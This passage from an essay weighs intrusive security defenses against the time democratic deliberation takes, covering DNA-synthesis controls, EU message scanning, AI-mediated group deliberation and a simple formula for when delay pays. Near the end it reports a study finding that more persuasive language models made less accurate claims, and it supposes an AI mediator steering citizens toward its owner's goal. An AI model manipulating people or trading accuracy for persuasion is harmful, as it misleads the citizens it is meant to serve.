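Another approach is to choose defenses that need less consent, such as the cleaner air in Buterin's d/acc program. Bostrom's narrower proposals put the burden on a small group. In one, a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. The scientists affected might object, but the proposal wouldn't require filming the rest of the population.

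The dispute in Europe is partly about the same choice. Parliament would allow searches only of suspects' messages, while many governments want companies to be able to search everyone's. Searching only suspects will miss an offender whom nobody has noticed. That may be acceptable for crimes that police can also investigate in other ways, but it is harder to accept if one unnoticed person could start a pandemic.

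Technical safeguards don't always settle disputes over intrusive defenses. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection group, says matching known images is effective and protects privacy. A group of security researchers argued in 2021 that matching on people's own devices amounts to bulk interception. The foundation can be right about today's system and the researchers about tomorrow's, because anyone who changes the list of images changes what the software looks for. Contact-tracing apps gave governments less to misuse because the data never reached them.

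### Can AI speed up deliberation?

AI might also shorten the debate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and selected the one with the broadest support. The members then criticized it, and the AI revised it.

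More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together. That preference is modest, but an AI can mediate thousands of groups at once, and there aren't nearly enough human mediators to do that.

Related methods have since been tried on a larger scale. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area in Kentucky proposed ideas for the region's future and cast more than a million votes on them in about a month. Software from Jigsaw, a Google unit, sorted the results and identified many proposals with wide support. The participants volunteered, and no proposal required them to give up a freedom.

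AI may save little time where the law requires several steps. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, a group of 99 citizens and a judge, considered the country's abortion law from October 2016 to April 2017, and voters changed the constitution in a referendum in May 2018. If AI had cut the assembly's six months to a week, the whole process would have taken 13 months instead of 19. The remaining time went to parliamentary work and a public campaign, which gave millions of people outside the assembly a chance to make up their minds.

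An AI that helps people agree could also steer them toward the outcome its owner wants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A government that wanted a new surveillance power quickly would have a motive to choose a persuasive AI mediator. Citizens could guard against this by comparing systems from different owners, but that would use some of the time the mediator saved.

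The groups that used the Habermas Machine also had nothing to lose by agreeing. In the EU talks, each side already knows the other's position in detail, so a better summary would help little. AI may be more useful earlier, for example by estimating how many innocent people a proposed system would flag.

### When delay is worth its risk

Some delay may be a price worth paying. Let p be the chance that, during the delay, an attack occurs that the measure would have prevented, and H the harm it would do. Let r be the amount by which deliberation lowers the chance of lasting abuse, and A the harm of that abuse. Waiting is then the better choice if:

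pH < rA

Suppose a year of debate about an intrusive defense lowers the chance of lasting abuse from 6 percent to 2 percent, and the chance of a preventable attack in that year is 1 percent. Waiting is better unless the attack would be more than four times as bad as the abuse. If many dangers arrive together and raise the chance of an attack to 13 percent, waiting is better only if the attack would be less than about a third as bad as the abuse.

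Nobody can measure these quantities well, and a frightened public will probably overestimate p. For the bulk collection of phone records, p seems to have been close to zero, so debating it for a year in 2001 would have done almost no harm. For a respirator stockpile or better air filters, r is close to zero because a government can hardly use them to oppress anyone, so there is little reason to wait. The hard cases are measures that would probably stop a real attack but that later voters might be unable to undo. A country could shorten the wait for these measures by starting the debate before anyone has invented the attack, but its citizens would then have to weigh a loss of privacy against a danger that may never appear.
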